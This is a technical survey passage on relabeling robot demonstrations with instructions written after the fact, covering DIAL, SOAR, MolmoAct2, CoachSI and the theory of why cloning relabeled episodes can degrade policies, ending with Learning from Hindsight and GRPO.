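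## Instructions written after the fact: play data, DIAL, SOAR and MolmoAct2

When a prompt may not match the robot's motion, a person or a VLM can write a new instruction based on the recording. In 2020 people did this by hand, but VLMs now do most of it. Most of these projects relabeled successful episodes, so they provide limited evidence about whether relabeling can make failed episodes useful.

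### Play data with no assigned task

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) used recordings in which operators had no assigned task. They steered a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons, and tried out whatever the scene allowed. The recordings have no intended-task label or success flag, so any sentence attached to them has to be an achieved-outcome label.

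Lynch and Sermanet cut about 7 hours of play into roughly 10 million overlapping windows of 1 to 2 seconds. Annotators then wrote instructions for 10,000 of the windows, or 0.1%. Each saw a looping clip with its first and last frames and answered "How do I go from start to finish?" Lynch and Sermanet asked them to describe only the main actions, as if telling another person how to produce a similar video.

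Many of the labels are ordinary tasks, such as "close the drawer", but others are "drop the object", "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing". These unusual labels are useful too. If the still moments are labeled "do nothing", the policy should be less likely to stay still when a user asks it to open the drawer. The Diffusion Policy that never left its rest pose had learned from idle frames that had no label of their own. The end of a dropped-cup episode would also be a correct example of "drop the cup".

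The windows without a sentence use their own last frame as the goal. One network turns a goal image into a vector, another does the same for a sentence, and a single policy learns to act on either:

loss = ½ × (imitation loss with image goals + imitation loss with sentences)

At run time the user gives only a sentence. The policy learns most of its motor skill without words, and the 10,000 sentences connect language to goals it can already reach.

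Working from camera images, this policy succeeded at 68.6% of instructions covering 18 tasks. The same network trained on 100 conventional demonstrations per task reached 20.0%. When the play data was cut to about 1.5 hours, the same amount as the demonstrations, the policy still reached 47.1%. The conventional demonstrations also had instructions written afterward, so the advantage must come from the variety of the play and from the image goals, not from the labels.

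About 74% of the test instructions also appeared in the training data. On instructions with unfamiliar synonyms, the success rate was 37.6%, or 60.2% when a pretrained language model encoded the sentences.

### DIAL: a few human descriptions and many automatic ones

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, wanted a policy that could follow new instructions without paying people to describe a whole dataset. They had 80,000 demonstrations from a mobile robot in an office kitchen, recorded under 551 fixed commands such as "pick water bottle". Their method, DIAL (Data-driven Instruction Augmentation for Language-conditioned Control), works like this:

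1. Show crowd workers the first and last frames of 2,800 episodes, and ask how they would command a robot to get from one to the other. Collect two descriptions per episode.
2. Fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pair each episode's two frames with the right description.
3. Assemble 18,719 candidate instructions from the crowd workers and the language model GPT-3.
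4. Use CLIP to score every candidate for each of the 80,000 episodes, and keep the likely ones.
5. Train a policy by behavior cloning on the original commands, the human descriptions and the new labels.

In step 4, the similarity scores become probabilities over the whole list:

P(instruction | first frame, last frame) ∝ exp(similarity / α)

where α is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favor the best match. The best version of DIAL keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.2. An episode can then get up to five new labels, or none if nothing on the list fits well. Giving no label would be the right choice for a missed grasp.

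Xiao and colleagues tested the policies on 60 instructions that weren't in the training data. DIAL raised success from 34 to 48 of 80 trials (42.5% to 60.0%). Most of the gain came from spatial instructions like "raise the left most can", where success rose from 46% to 68%. That makes sense, because the frames show which of three cans the operator took, and a command to pick up a can doesn't specify it.

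More varied wording alone didn't help. Xiao and colleagues tried swapping in synonyms, having GPT-3 rewrite the instructions, and adding random noise to the sentence vectors, all without looking at the episode. Policies trained this way scored between 27.5% and 33.8%, below the 42.5% without any new labels. The human descriptions also mattered. A policy trained on DIAL's labels and the original commands, but not the human descriptions, reached only 36.7%.

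### More labels or truer ones

Xiao and colleagues could get more labels by loosening the rule in step 4, but they would also get more false ones. Human raters judged the accuracy of CLIP's choices on a sample of 50 episodes.

| Labels kept | Relabeled examples | Accurate | Success on unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per episode | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 per episode | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
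| Best 10 per episode | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Increasing the number of labels from 38,516 to 800,000 cut success from 60.0% to 35.0%, no better than adding no labels. CLIP's 20th choice for an episode was accurate only 20% of the time. Stricter filtering, which dropped more than half of the 38,516 labels, made little difference to success. Label accuracy may not explain every difference in success, since the first and fifth rows have almost equally accurate labels but differ by 10 points. With 80 trials per policy, that difference could be chance.

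Surprisingly, the best policy learned from labels of which about 31% were false. Many of the false labels may have been wrong only in a detail. For an episode in which the robot put a green can in a white bowl, CLIP's top ten sentences included some about a silver can and a blue can. If the scene has only one can, such a sentence is still paired with the right motion. The training data also kept the original commands, which were true.

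They were true because the teleoperators had discarded failed and unsafe demonstrations before labeling began. DIAL therefore shows that achieved-outcome labels can add detail to successes. In the cup example, DIAL would relabel the 60 successes with sentences such as "put the left cup in the bowl", and the 12 sponge episodes would already have been discarded.

DIAL would also have trouble with some failures because it uses only the first and last frames. If the robot lifts the cup and drops it close to where it started, the two frames look almost the same, and the best-matching sentence may not describe lifting at all.

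### SOAR: the achieved outcome as a picture

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, collected data that did contain many failures. Their system, SOAR (Scaled Collection for Autonomous Improvement), ran five small robot arms for several weeks and recorded more than 30,000 episodes. Each attempt goes like this:

1. A VLM looks at the table and determines which tasks on a fixed list are possible. SOAR chooses the one with the fewest attempts so far.
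2. An image-editing model called SuSIE takes the camera image and the instruction and generates a picture of how the scene should look a little later.
3. A policy that receives pictures instead of words spends 20 timesteps trying to reach that scene. Steps 2 and 3 run five times.
4. The VLM looks at the final frame and judges whether the robot completed the task.

If the robot fails, nobody resets the scene. The VLM just proposes something else from where the objects ended up.

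Training on these episodes doesn't use SuSIE's pictures. For each moment in a recording, the goal is a real frame from at most 12 timesteps later in the same episode, and the policy learns to copy

p(action | current image, image the robot actually reached)

This label is true whatever the prompt was, as are the real frames among π0.7's subgoal images. Even a missed grasp becomes usable, because SuSIE may well generate an image of the gripper next to the cup as a subgoal on the way to a grasp.

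Words affect the robot only through SuSIE, which Zhou and colleagues never retrain, so a badly labeled episode can't change which object the robot associates with the word "cup". But practice can't correct SuSIE's mistakes either. If SuSIE draws the sponge in the bowl when asked for the cup, a better policy will put the sponge in the bowl more reliably.

### What SOAR's robots learned

Zhou and colleagues started from a policy pretrained on BridgeData V2, a large dataset collected mostly by teleoperation, and gathered about 120 robot-hours of practice in ten scenes. After they trained the policy on a scene's own practice data, average success rose from 28% to 57%. The tasks included moving a block in and out of a bowl, opening a drawer and folding a cloth.

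On six tasks from three of the scenes, they also trained an ordinary language-conditioned policy on the practice data, using the VLM's proposed task as the label.

| Policy | Before practice | With data from the same scene | With data from all ten scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| Language-conditioned cloning | 0% | 32% | 28% |

SOAR finished well ahead of the language-conditioned policy, but it had much of that lead from the start because SuSIE had learned about unfamiliar objects from internet images. Practice in the scene added 25 percentage points for SOAR and 32 for the language-conditioned policy. Zhou and colleagues stress that data from other scenes helped SOAR and hurt the language-conditioned policy. All the per-task rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten trials per task. If so, with the data from other scenes, SOAR went from 35 to 39 successes out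 of 60 and the language-conditioned policy went from 19 to 17, and either change could be due to chance.

Even so, picture labels should cope better with this data. Both policies trained on episodes that the VLM judged successful, and Zhou and colleagues checked its judgments on 546 episodes by hand. It recognized every real success, but only 63% of the episodes it marked as successes were genuine. If that rate held in the training data, 37% of the "successes" were failures. The language-conditioned policy would have trained on these failures as if the robot had done the intended task, but for SOAR's picture policy they would still be correct examples of how to reach whatever the robot reached.

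SOAR didn't deliberately train on failures, though. The VLM judged 20,564 of the 30,582 released episodes to be failures, and Zhou and colleagues leave training on them to future work. (An appendix says that SOAR "does not use" the success labels, which probably means the policy doesn't receive them as an input.) Adding those failures back would have directly tested whether picture labels make them useful.

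SOAR tested DIAL on real failures by fine-tuning CLIP on BridgeData V2, relabeling all the rollouts from one scene, including the failed ones, and training a language-conditioned policy on the result. That policy never succeeded at putting a green block into a bowl or taking it out. The policy trained on the same scene's VLM-judged successes, with the proposed tasks as labels, succeeded 50% and 40% of the time, respectively. Filtered intended-task labels therefore worked better than automatic achieved-outcome labels in this test.

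Zhou and colleagues blame the quality of DIAL's sentences. Results from one scene with two tasks are weak evidence against relabeling in general, but poor labels are a common problem. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, which relabels failures during reinforcement learning, also warns that a VLM's descriptions can be poorly grounded in the scene.

### MolmoAct2: a new label written with the old one in view

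*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) points out that DIAL picks instructions from a fixed list and needs fine-tuning on robot data. Newer VLMs can write new instructions without a list or fine-tuning. In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one of these VLMs, Qwen3.5-27B, to rewrite the instructions in seven robot datasets, including successful episodes from DROID. They then trained MolmoAct2, an open VLA released in May 2026, on the relabeled data.

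The VLM receives 12 evenly spaced frames from each working camera, along with the original instruction. It is prompted to write a command that covers everything the robot arm does, and to check the wrist camera before mentioning a grasp. The prompt also includes a random target length of 5 to 25 words to vary the style.

| Dataset | Unique labels before | Unique labels after |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM (two-armed robot) | 34 | 11,448 |
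| MolmoAct2-SO100/101 (hobbyists' recordings) | 707 | 16,205 |
| BC-Z | 104 | 9,981 |
| RT-1 | 598 | 16,729 |
| BridgeData V2 | 19,973 | 35,096 |
| MolmoAct2-DROID | 49,623 | 55,905 |
| All seven, including the older MolmoAct dataset | 71,121 | 146,485 |

The total roughly doubled, from 22% to 46% of episodes. The largest relative changes were in datasets where operators had repeated a few commands thousands of times. DROID changed little because crowd workers had already described its successful episodes.

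Unique labels aren't necessarily informative. Two identical motions could get sentences of 6 and 20 words just because the target length differed. DIAL's synonym experiment also increased variety, but it didn't help. The useful additions are details that distinguish one episode from another, such as the object's color or position. A count of unique sentences doesn't show whether labels differ in these details or only in wording.

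### Does the old instruction pull the new one toward the intention?

The MolmoAct2 prompt presents the original instruction as the task in the video. This should help for most episodes, since a VLM is less likely to label a pipette as a pen if the instruction mentions a pipette. A placeholder such as "lerobot_test" probably does little harm, because it suggests no particular object or motion.

The risk is greatest when the old label is plausible but wrong. Suppose the VLM is given a sponge episode and a prompt that describes the task as putting the cup in the bowl. If the gripper hides most of the sponge, the VLM could write "pick up the cup and place it in the bowl", which matches the prompt and seems right after a quick look at the frames. The new sentence would repeat the old error in more detail, and an engineer might trust it more because it appears to describe the video.

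The instructions to describe every action and verify each grasp have the opposite effect, and they may be enough to catch a missed grasp. They help less when the robot picks up the wrong object, because the wrist camera still shows an object in the gripper.

An easy test would be to give the VLM the same videos with the original instruction, with no instruction and with an instruction from another task, then count how often the new label names the wrong object. If the swapped instructions lead to many more errors, the VLM is relying more on the prompt than on the frames.

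*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a similar check for annotations produced from simulator data. A VLM had to identify the object in 207 segments without seeing the label or the task name, and the authors treated its disagreements with the annotations as cases to inspect. They also reviewed 50 random segments and agreed with the annotated object in 48.

Fang and colleagues report counts of unique labels but no accuracy figure, either in their account of the annotation method or in its appendix. A basic check wouldn't take long. For *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), professional annotators reviewed 300 VLM-written instructions for videos of people and found 290 accurate. That is encouraging, but human videos are probably easier to describe than a robot's near misses. *FineVLA* (2026) describes a more laborious safeguard, in which people verified detailed instructions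 for 47,159 trajectories selected from about 972,000.

The damage to MolmoAct2 is probably limited, because most of its data comes from people completing the task they were given. The hobbyists' recordings are the most likely exception. Fang and colleagues used an automatic reward model to remove low-quality contributions, but they accepted or rejected whole datasets based on a few sampled episodes. A failed episode in a mostly good dataset could therefore remain and get a confidently worded new label. Applying the same prompt to a folder of failed rollouts would probably cause more labeling problems.

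### CoachSI: replacing step commands with the overall task

MolmoAct2's new labels are usually more detailed than the old ones. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, instead replaced detailed commands with the overall task. They used long simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. Their policy succeeded at 79.2% of single-skill tasks but often stopped partway through a longer one. When they ran the policy onward from these stalls with the same instruction, 97% of attempts made no further progress in the next 320 timesteps.

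Their solution is a VLM coach that watches the robot, picks the next unfinished step from a short list and sends that step to the policy in place of the overall task. The coach never controls the arm. In tests on two policies, always naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it after a stall. That was a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%, so the robot still failed to complete the step after most stalls.

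Tao and colleagues then ran the coached policy in 100 scenes for each of 18 tasks and kept the 694 rollouts that completed the whole task. They replaced every step command in these rollouts with the overall task. For example, the moment after the croissant lands in the pan was labeled with a command to turn on the burner and is now labeled with the full instruction. This gives the policy an example of what to do next at a point where it used to stall.

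The simulator has confirmed that the robot completed the overall task, so relabeling does not turn a failure into a success. The new label is an achieved-outcome label that also matches the intended task.

To compare sources of data, they fine-tuned the policy several times, varying only a fifth of the training samples and using human demonstrations for the rest. The policy is a world model that also generates actions, and they updated only the part that predicts video. Each version then attempted 1,080 episodes in new scenes, with only the overall task as its instruction.

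| Varied part of the training data | Success |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes without a coach | 51.9% |
| Coached successes with the step commands kept | 51.7% |
| Coached successes relabeled with the overall task | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same recordings, so they isolate the effect of the label. Relabeling added 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 11.3). This is much stronger evidence for relabeling than the DIAL or SOAR experiments provide, because those changed several things at once. However, the test favors the relabeled version, whose training labels match the test instructions. Tao and colleagues didn't test whether this version still follows step commands as well as before.

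The 59.3% result used a coach that received a text description of the simulator's state. With a coach that received only camera images, the relabeled version reached 56.8%, still higher than the versions without coached data.

Filtering out the failed rollouts was also important because it removes most of the harm from the coach's bad advice. Without fine-tuning, keeping the image-only coach active during the test lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%, because the coach also redirected some episodes that the policy would have completed alone.

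It also throws away some good behavior. If the robot puts the croissant in the pan but never turns on the burner, the whole rollout is discarded, even though its first half correctly demonstrates the step the coach asked for. Saving that half would require cutting the episode into segments and keeping the step command as the label.

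## Why imitating relabeled episodes can make a policy worse

A policy that imitates relabeled episodes can perform worse than the policy that produced them, even when every achieved-outcome label is true. The form of relabeling that became popular avoids much of this problem because it uses the episodes to estimate how good each action was instead of copying the actions.

### Goals that software can read off the state

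*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea of relabeling with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it still shows how to hit that spot.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a target position and received a reward of −1 at every timestep until the object was close enough. An untrained policy almost never gets the object there, so nearly every attempt earns the same reward and the policy has little to learn from. Hindsight experience replay stores each attempt with its original target, then stores it again with positions the object reached as the targets and recalculates the rewards, so some of the stored attempts become successes.

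Relabeling produced large gains. In a toy problem where a program flips one bit at a time to match a target string, the learner solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. On the simulated arm, the same learning algorithm failed at pushing, sliding and pick-and-place without relabeling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. The pick-and-place policy then worked on a real arm in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

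Relabeling is easy here because the goal is a position. A simple function returns the object's final position, and that label is always true. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* points out that when a policy follows instructions in words, someone has to infer from the robot's behavior which instruction it fulfilled.

Hindsight experience replay also doesn't assume that the relabeled actions were good. Its value function scores each action for a given goal, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores. If the robot pushed a box to some spot by a roundabout route, the value function can learn that the route was slow, and the policy can switch to a faster one.

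Later methods dropped the value function and cloned the relabeled episodes. This is much easier to implement, but *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) notes that cloning uses a relabeled episode only as a good example of its new goal and ignores the evidence that the episode's actions missed the original goal.

### What the clone learns

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what cloning relabeled episodes does to a policy. By Bayes' rule, an ideal clone satisfies

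p(action | observation, outcome) ∝ p(outcome | observation, action) × p(action | observation)

The last factor contains no command. It is the average behavior over every command the robot received:

p(action | observation) = sum over commands of p(command | observation) × p(action | observation, command)

The clone first averages the policy's behavior across all commands, then gives more weight to actions that tend to produce the requested outcome. This reweighting makes the clone at least as good at producing the outcome as the average behavior was. But before relabeling, the policy may already have done better than that average when given the right command, and the averaging discards whatever it had learned about that command.

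Eysenbach and colleagues prove by counterexample that this can lower the return by more than the reweighting raises it. In some environments, the clone does worse than the policy that collected the data, and each further round of collecting, relabeling and cloning makes it worse again. In their counterexample, which has one state and two tasks, the return falls by about 13%.

The analysis assumes that a policy collected the data under varying commands, that each episode gets a label for an outcome it reached, and that the clone is exact. Because the clone is already exact, more data or a larger network can't fix the problem. But the theorem shows only that such environments exist, not that they are common.

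### Two commands and two actions

A small example shows the effect. Commands A and B are equally common, and the robot takes one action per episode. Commanded A, it takes action 1 with probability 0.9. Commanded B, it takes action 1 with probability 0.1. Action 1 yields outcome A with probability 0.6, action 2 yields A with probability 0.4, and the outcome is otherwise B. In 1,000 episodes, we would expect:

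| Command | Action | Episodes | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 450 | 270 | 180 |
| A | 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 450 | 180 | 270 |

Commanded A, the robot succeeds in 290 of 500 episodes, or 58%. After relabeling, all 500 episodes in the "Outcome A" column become demonstrations of A, and only 300 of them used action 1. The clone therefore takes action 1 with probability 0.6, and its success rate is

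0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The relabeled failures cause the drop, even though their new labels are all true. Of the 210 episodes in which the robot was told to do B and produced A, 180 used action 2, which is the worse action for A.

Filtering keeps only the 290 episodes with command A and outcome A. Action 1 accounts for 270 of these, or about 93%, and cloning them gives a success rate of about 58.6%. If the process is repeated, the filtered policy's success rate approaches 60%, the best possible rate, while the relabeled policy's stays at 52%.

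Relabeling would do better if the actions had more control over the outcome. Suppose action 1 yields A with probability q and action 2 yields A with probability 1 − q. When asked for A, the relabeled clone then takes action 1 with probability q, compared with 0.9 without relabeling. Relabeling helps if q is above 0.9 and hurts if q is between 0.5 and 0.9. It helps when the outcome indicates the right action more reliably than the command did.

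By this standard, the 12 sponge episodes from the earlier cup example should be fairly safe to relabel. When a sponge ends up in the bowl, the robot almost certainly grasped it, so the original instruction, "put the cup in the bowl", described the robot's actions poorly. When a cup rolls away after a fumbled grasp, where it lands is a much weaker clue to what the robot should have done.

The damage is worse when some commands are more common than others. If A is nine times as common as B in the same example, with q = 0.6, the policy takes action 1 most of the time. Success at A falls only from 58% to about 57%, but success at B falls from 58% to 45%. A second round lowers B to about 44%, and further rounds push it toward 40%, the success rate if the policy always took action 1. Robot datasets often have a few very common instructions, so the rare ones are most at risk.

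### When averaging matters for robots

According to Eysenbach and colleagues, averaging across tasks can help when the tasks call for similar actions, because it gives a less noisy estimate of the right action. It has no effect when the tasks lead to entirely different states. It does harm when different tasks pass through the same states but need different actions there.

This is a problem for instruction following because averaging can harm a policy in the same scenes that require it to use the instruction, such as those in LIBERO-Goal. DIAL had less of this risk because it added labels only to successful demonstrations, so the new labels mostly described the same motion as the original commands.

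The problem disappears if every episode has the same command, because then there is nothing to average. That is why relabeling did no harm to "put the cup in the bowl" in the example of 100 attempts, which all had that instruction. It could do harm if the dataset also contained failed sponge attempts in which the robot happened to put the cup in the bowl. Eysenbach and colleagues show that if a user cares about only one outcome, repeatedly collecting data under the command for that outcome and cloning the relabeled results leads to the best policy, provided each update is exact.

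### Undoing the average

For several commands, they propose a correction called normalized outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning. It trains a second clone that receives neither a command nor an outcome, and uses it to divide out the average behavior:

corrected policy ∝ (relabeled clone / clone without labels) × original policy under the command

In the equal two-command example, action 1 under A gets a weight of (0.6 / 0.5) × 0.9 = 1.08, and action 2 gets (0.4 / 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.08. That makes the probability of action 1 about 0.93 and the success rate about 58.6%, the same as with filtering. With little data, the correction could still beat filtering, because it also uses the failures to estimate what each action leads to.

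Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a stricter version converges to a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes that the numbers of states, actions and tasks are finite and that imitation is exact. It also requires keeping a relabeled episode only if the policy was about equally likely to produce it under the old and new commands. In the two-command example, these probabilities differ by a factor of nine, so a strict rule would discard every relabeled failure.

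The guarantee is also weak in practice. It bounds the gap to the best policy by

2γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is how far the ratio of those probabilities may be from 1, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The returns lie between 0 and 1. With a typical γ of 0.99, the bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00005. In their main experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues skip the discarding rule altogether, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

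That version helped where the theory suggests it should. On five simulated goal-reaching tasks from earlier work, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% with data skewed toward bad actions and 62% with a skewed choice of goals. In a small navigation problem where one goal was nine times as common as the other, ordinary relabeled cloning failed to learn the best route to the rare goal, as in the unequal version of the two-command example. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect the standard benchmarks are accidentally easy because the data in them is close to uniform.

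They also asked whether every episode should count as a success at something. On a one-dimensional grid, they compared labeling every position as a success at going left or right with labeling only the outermost positions as successes and discarding the rest. Discarding the other positions hurt performance when data was scarce but helped when it was plentiful. For robots, this suggests that a label like "move the gripper next to the cup" may be worth having in a small dataset but not in a large one.

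### Lucky outcomes

In the two-command example, averaging made the policy worse only because an action meant for B could still produce A by luck. Such luck can cause serious problems even when the right action is obvious.

Imagine 20 careful attempts to put a cup on a plate, of which 18 succeed. The dataset also contains 200 episodes in which the robot dropped the cup near the plate while doing something else, and in 10 of these the cup happened to land on it. Relabeling gives 28 demonstrations of "put the cup on the plate", and 10 of them show the robot dropping the cup. A clone would drop it in about 36% of attempts, and its success rate would be about

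0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

compared with 0.90 for the careful attempts. The clone never sees the 190 drops that missed, because none of them gets the plate label.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the same problem in policies that take a desired reward as input. In their gambling example, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. If the data contains both actions equally often, a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 come from the gamble. A policy given 1 as its desired reward therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it trains on.

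They prove that a clone with unlimited data and capacity can reach a goal every time only under a strict condition. Once we know the actions so far, learning that the episode reached the goal must tell us nothing more about how the environment behaved. Few real grasps meet this condition, since even a good grasp sometimes slips. But the theorem doesn't rule out relabeling on a real robot, because a policy that sometimes misses its goal may still be no worse than it was before.

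*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a mismatch between the definition of success and the actual objective. When the two match, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve a policy. In the gambling example they differ, because success means receiving 1 while the objective is the average reward. Filtering robot episodes by whether they fulfilled their instruction doesn't have this mismatch. A lucky success can stay in the filtered data, but the action behind it appears there only as often as it worked. The plate example is worse because relabeling adds accidents from other tasks, and these can outnumber real attempts.

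Luck also limits what repeated relabeling can achieve. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved that cloning relabeled episodes is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments, even with unlimited data and perfect networks. An earlier proof that this cloning optimizes a lower bound on goal-reaching performance had suggested that it would always converge to the best policy. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl (2025) gave explicit estimates of how convergence and stability depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

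### Labels that don't depend on luck

One remedy is to label episodes by what the robot controlled. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, works in three steps:

1. Sort the episodes into groups, and train the grouping so that an episode's group gives no extra help in predicting how the environment responds.
2. Calculate the average reward of each group.
3. Train the policy with this average as its input, instead of the reward that the episode happened to earn.

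In the gambling example, all the gambles, including those that paid off, can go into one group with a poor average. ESPER reached the maximum score of 1.0 there, compared with −0.02 for a policy trained on each episode's own reward. It also did better on the board game Connect Four (0.99 versus 0.80) and the number puzzle 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57), where the maximum is also 1.0.

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) follows the same principle and reports better results in highly random environments, with a guarantee that its policies achieve the outcomes they are conditioned on. The method still can't combine good parts of different episodes into a better one.

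The equivalent in language would be to label all 200 drops "drop the cup near the plate." This label is true wherever the cup lands, so it doesn't turn 10 accidents into demonstrations of careful placement. However, users rarely want a robot to drop a cup.

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2022) avoids relabeling. Its method, GoFAR, learns a value function from recorded data and then imitates each action with a weight based on how much the action helps. Ma and colleagues added random noise to a simulated arm's movements and collected new data at each noise level. At the lowest level, GoFAR kept its performance while all the methods that relabel got worse. At the highest level, GoFAR's performance fell by a similar amount to theirs. Ma and colleagues attribute the relabeling methods' decline to false positives, meaning goals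 that the arm reached because of the noise.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of relabeling because the methods differ in other ways too. The cloning methods in the same paper also did very badly on ordinary data without relabeling. When recordings are mostly random, very few episodes reach their original goal, so filtering for success leaves hardly any data. The two-command example is more favorable for filtering because 58% of its episodes succeed.

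### Relabeling as a guess about intentions

A more careful relabeler could ask which task an episode would be a good attempt at, instead of which outcomes it happened to reach. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat this as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone was trying to do from how they acted. They derive the ideal probability of giving an episode a particular task label:

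p(task | episode) ∝ p(task) × exp(total reward for the task) / Z(task)

Z is large for tasks where high rewards are easy to get. Dividing by Z stops the relabeler from giving every episode the easiest task. In a language dataset, "move the arm" is true of nearly every episode, so a relabeler that checked only whether a label was true could give nearly every episode that label.

Relabeling a goal with the final state is a special case in which missing the goal carries an infinite penalty. The paper proves that ideal relabeling never moves the data further from a target distribution of good behavior. This is consistent with the 2022 result because the two measure different things. With an infinite penalty, any failure puts the original data infinitely far from the target, so relabeling the two-command example counts as improving the data even though the cloned policy's success falls from 58%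 to 52%.

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* removed the task labels from competent demonstrations, inferred new ones and cloned the relabeled data. This worked much better than cloning without labels, but because the demonstrations were competent, the experiments don't settle whether the method helps with failures.

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) uses a simpler test. They score a new episode on a random sample of tasks, compare it with past episodes on each one, and relabel it with the task where it ranks highest. This gave better final performance than hindsight experience replay on two simulated reaching tasks that also involved avoiding an obstacle and saving energy. It also beat relabeling with random tasks in all five environments they tested.

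Ranking episodes helps when some successes are visibly better than others. It can't filter out lucky successes if the reward is only yes or no, because a cup that lands on the plate by accident scores the same as one the robot placed there. Li and colleagues also trained their policies with value learning rather than cloning, so their results don't show that careful relabeling would make cloning safe.

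### Imitating only the useful actions

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, directly compared cloning with value learning. They point out that a relabeled action is certain to be good only for reaching the next state, and may have been part of a detour if the goal was reached many steps later.

The paper's own method, hindsight divergence minimization, combines value learning with selective cloning. The value function estimates how many steps remain before the goal. The policy imitates a relabeled action only if that action brings the goal closer by more than a set amount. The table shows success rates on five simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs.

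| Task | Cloning only | Value learning only | Value learning and cloning of all actions | Value learning and selective cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating four rooms | 78.3% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 96.3% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 50.0% | 50.8% | 35.3% | 57.6% |
| Pushing a puck | 44.7% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 66.0% |
| Opening a door | 19.1% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 88.6% |
| Turning a valve | 16.8% | 20.2% | 16.9% | 27.9% |

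All four methods trained on relabeled goals. Value learning's average fell on all five tasks when it was combined with cloning every action, and rose on all five when the cloning was selective. Some of these differences, such as the 2-point drop on pushing a puck, are small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern is consistent. It suggests that the relabeled episodes were useful and that the harm came from imitating them indiscriminately.

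Cloning alone did almost as well as value learning at landing and turning a valve, but much worse at opening a door. Relabeled imitation did even worse in a robot test in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, where it scored 1.5%.

Luck can also bias value learning. If a drop gets the plate label only when the cup landed on the plate, the value function will overrate dropping. Keeping the original goals, as hindsight experience replay does, adds some evidence from failures. But the 190 drops that missed the plate happened during other tasks, so they correct the estimate only if someone also stores them as failed attempts at "put the cup on the plate".

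## Learning from Hindsight: relabeling failures during reinforcement learning

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) trains a VLA by trial and error and relabels rollouts in groups. A VLM writes a new instruction based on one failed rollout, then scores every rollout in the group against it. For example, if a robot drops a cup in all eight rollouts and the cup lands on a plate in one of them, the group has one success and seven failures under the new instruction "put the cup on the plate".

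Xu, Jiang and colleagues, mostly at MIT, developed the method in *Learning More from Less* (2026), another version of which is titled *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, a robot is told to "close the microwave" but picks up a mug instead. The rollout fails under its intended-task label but would succeed under the label "pick up the mug".

### Why a group of failures gives no signal

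LfH builds on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on math problems. Unlike RECAP, GRPO needs no value function, because it just compares attempts with each other. The robot tries the same instruction several times, each rollout gets a reward of 1 or 0, and

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

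All the actions in a rollout share its advantage. Training makes them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a group of eight rollouts with two successes, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate.

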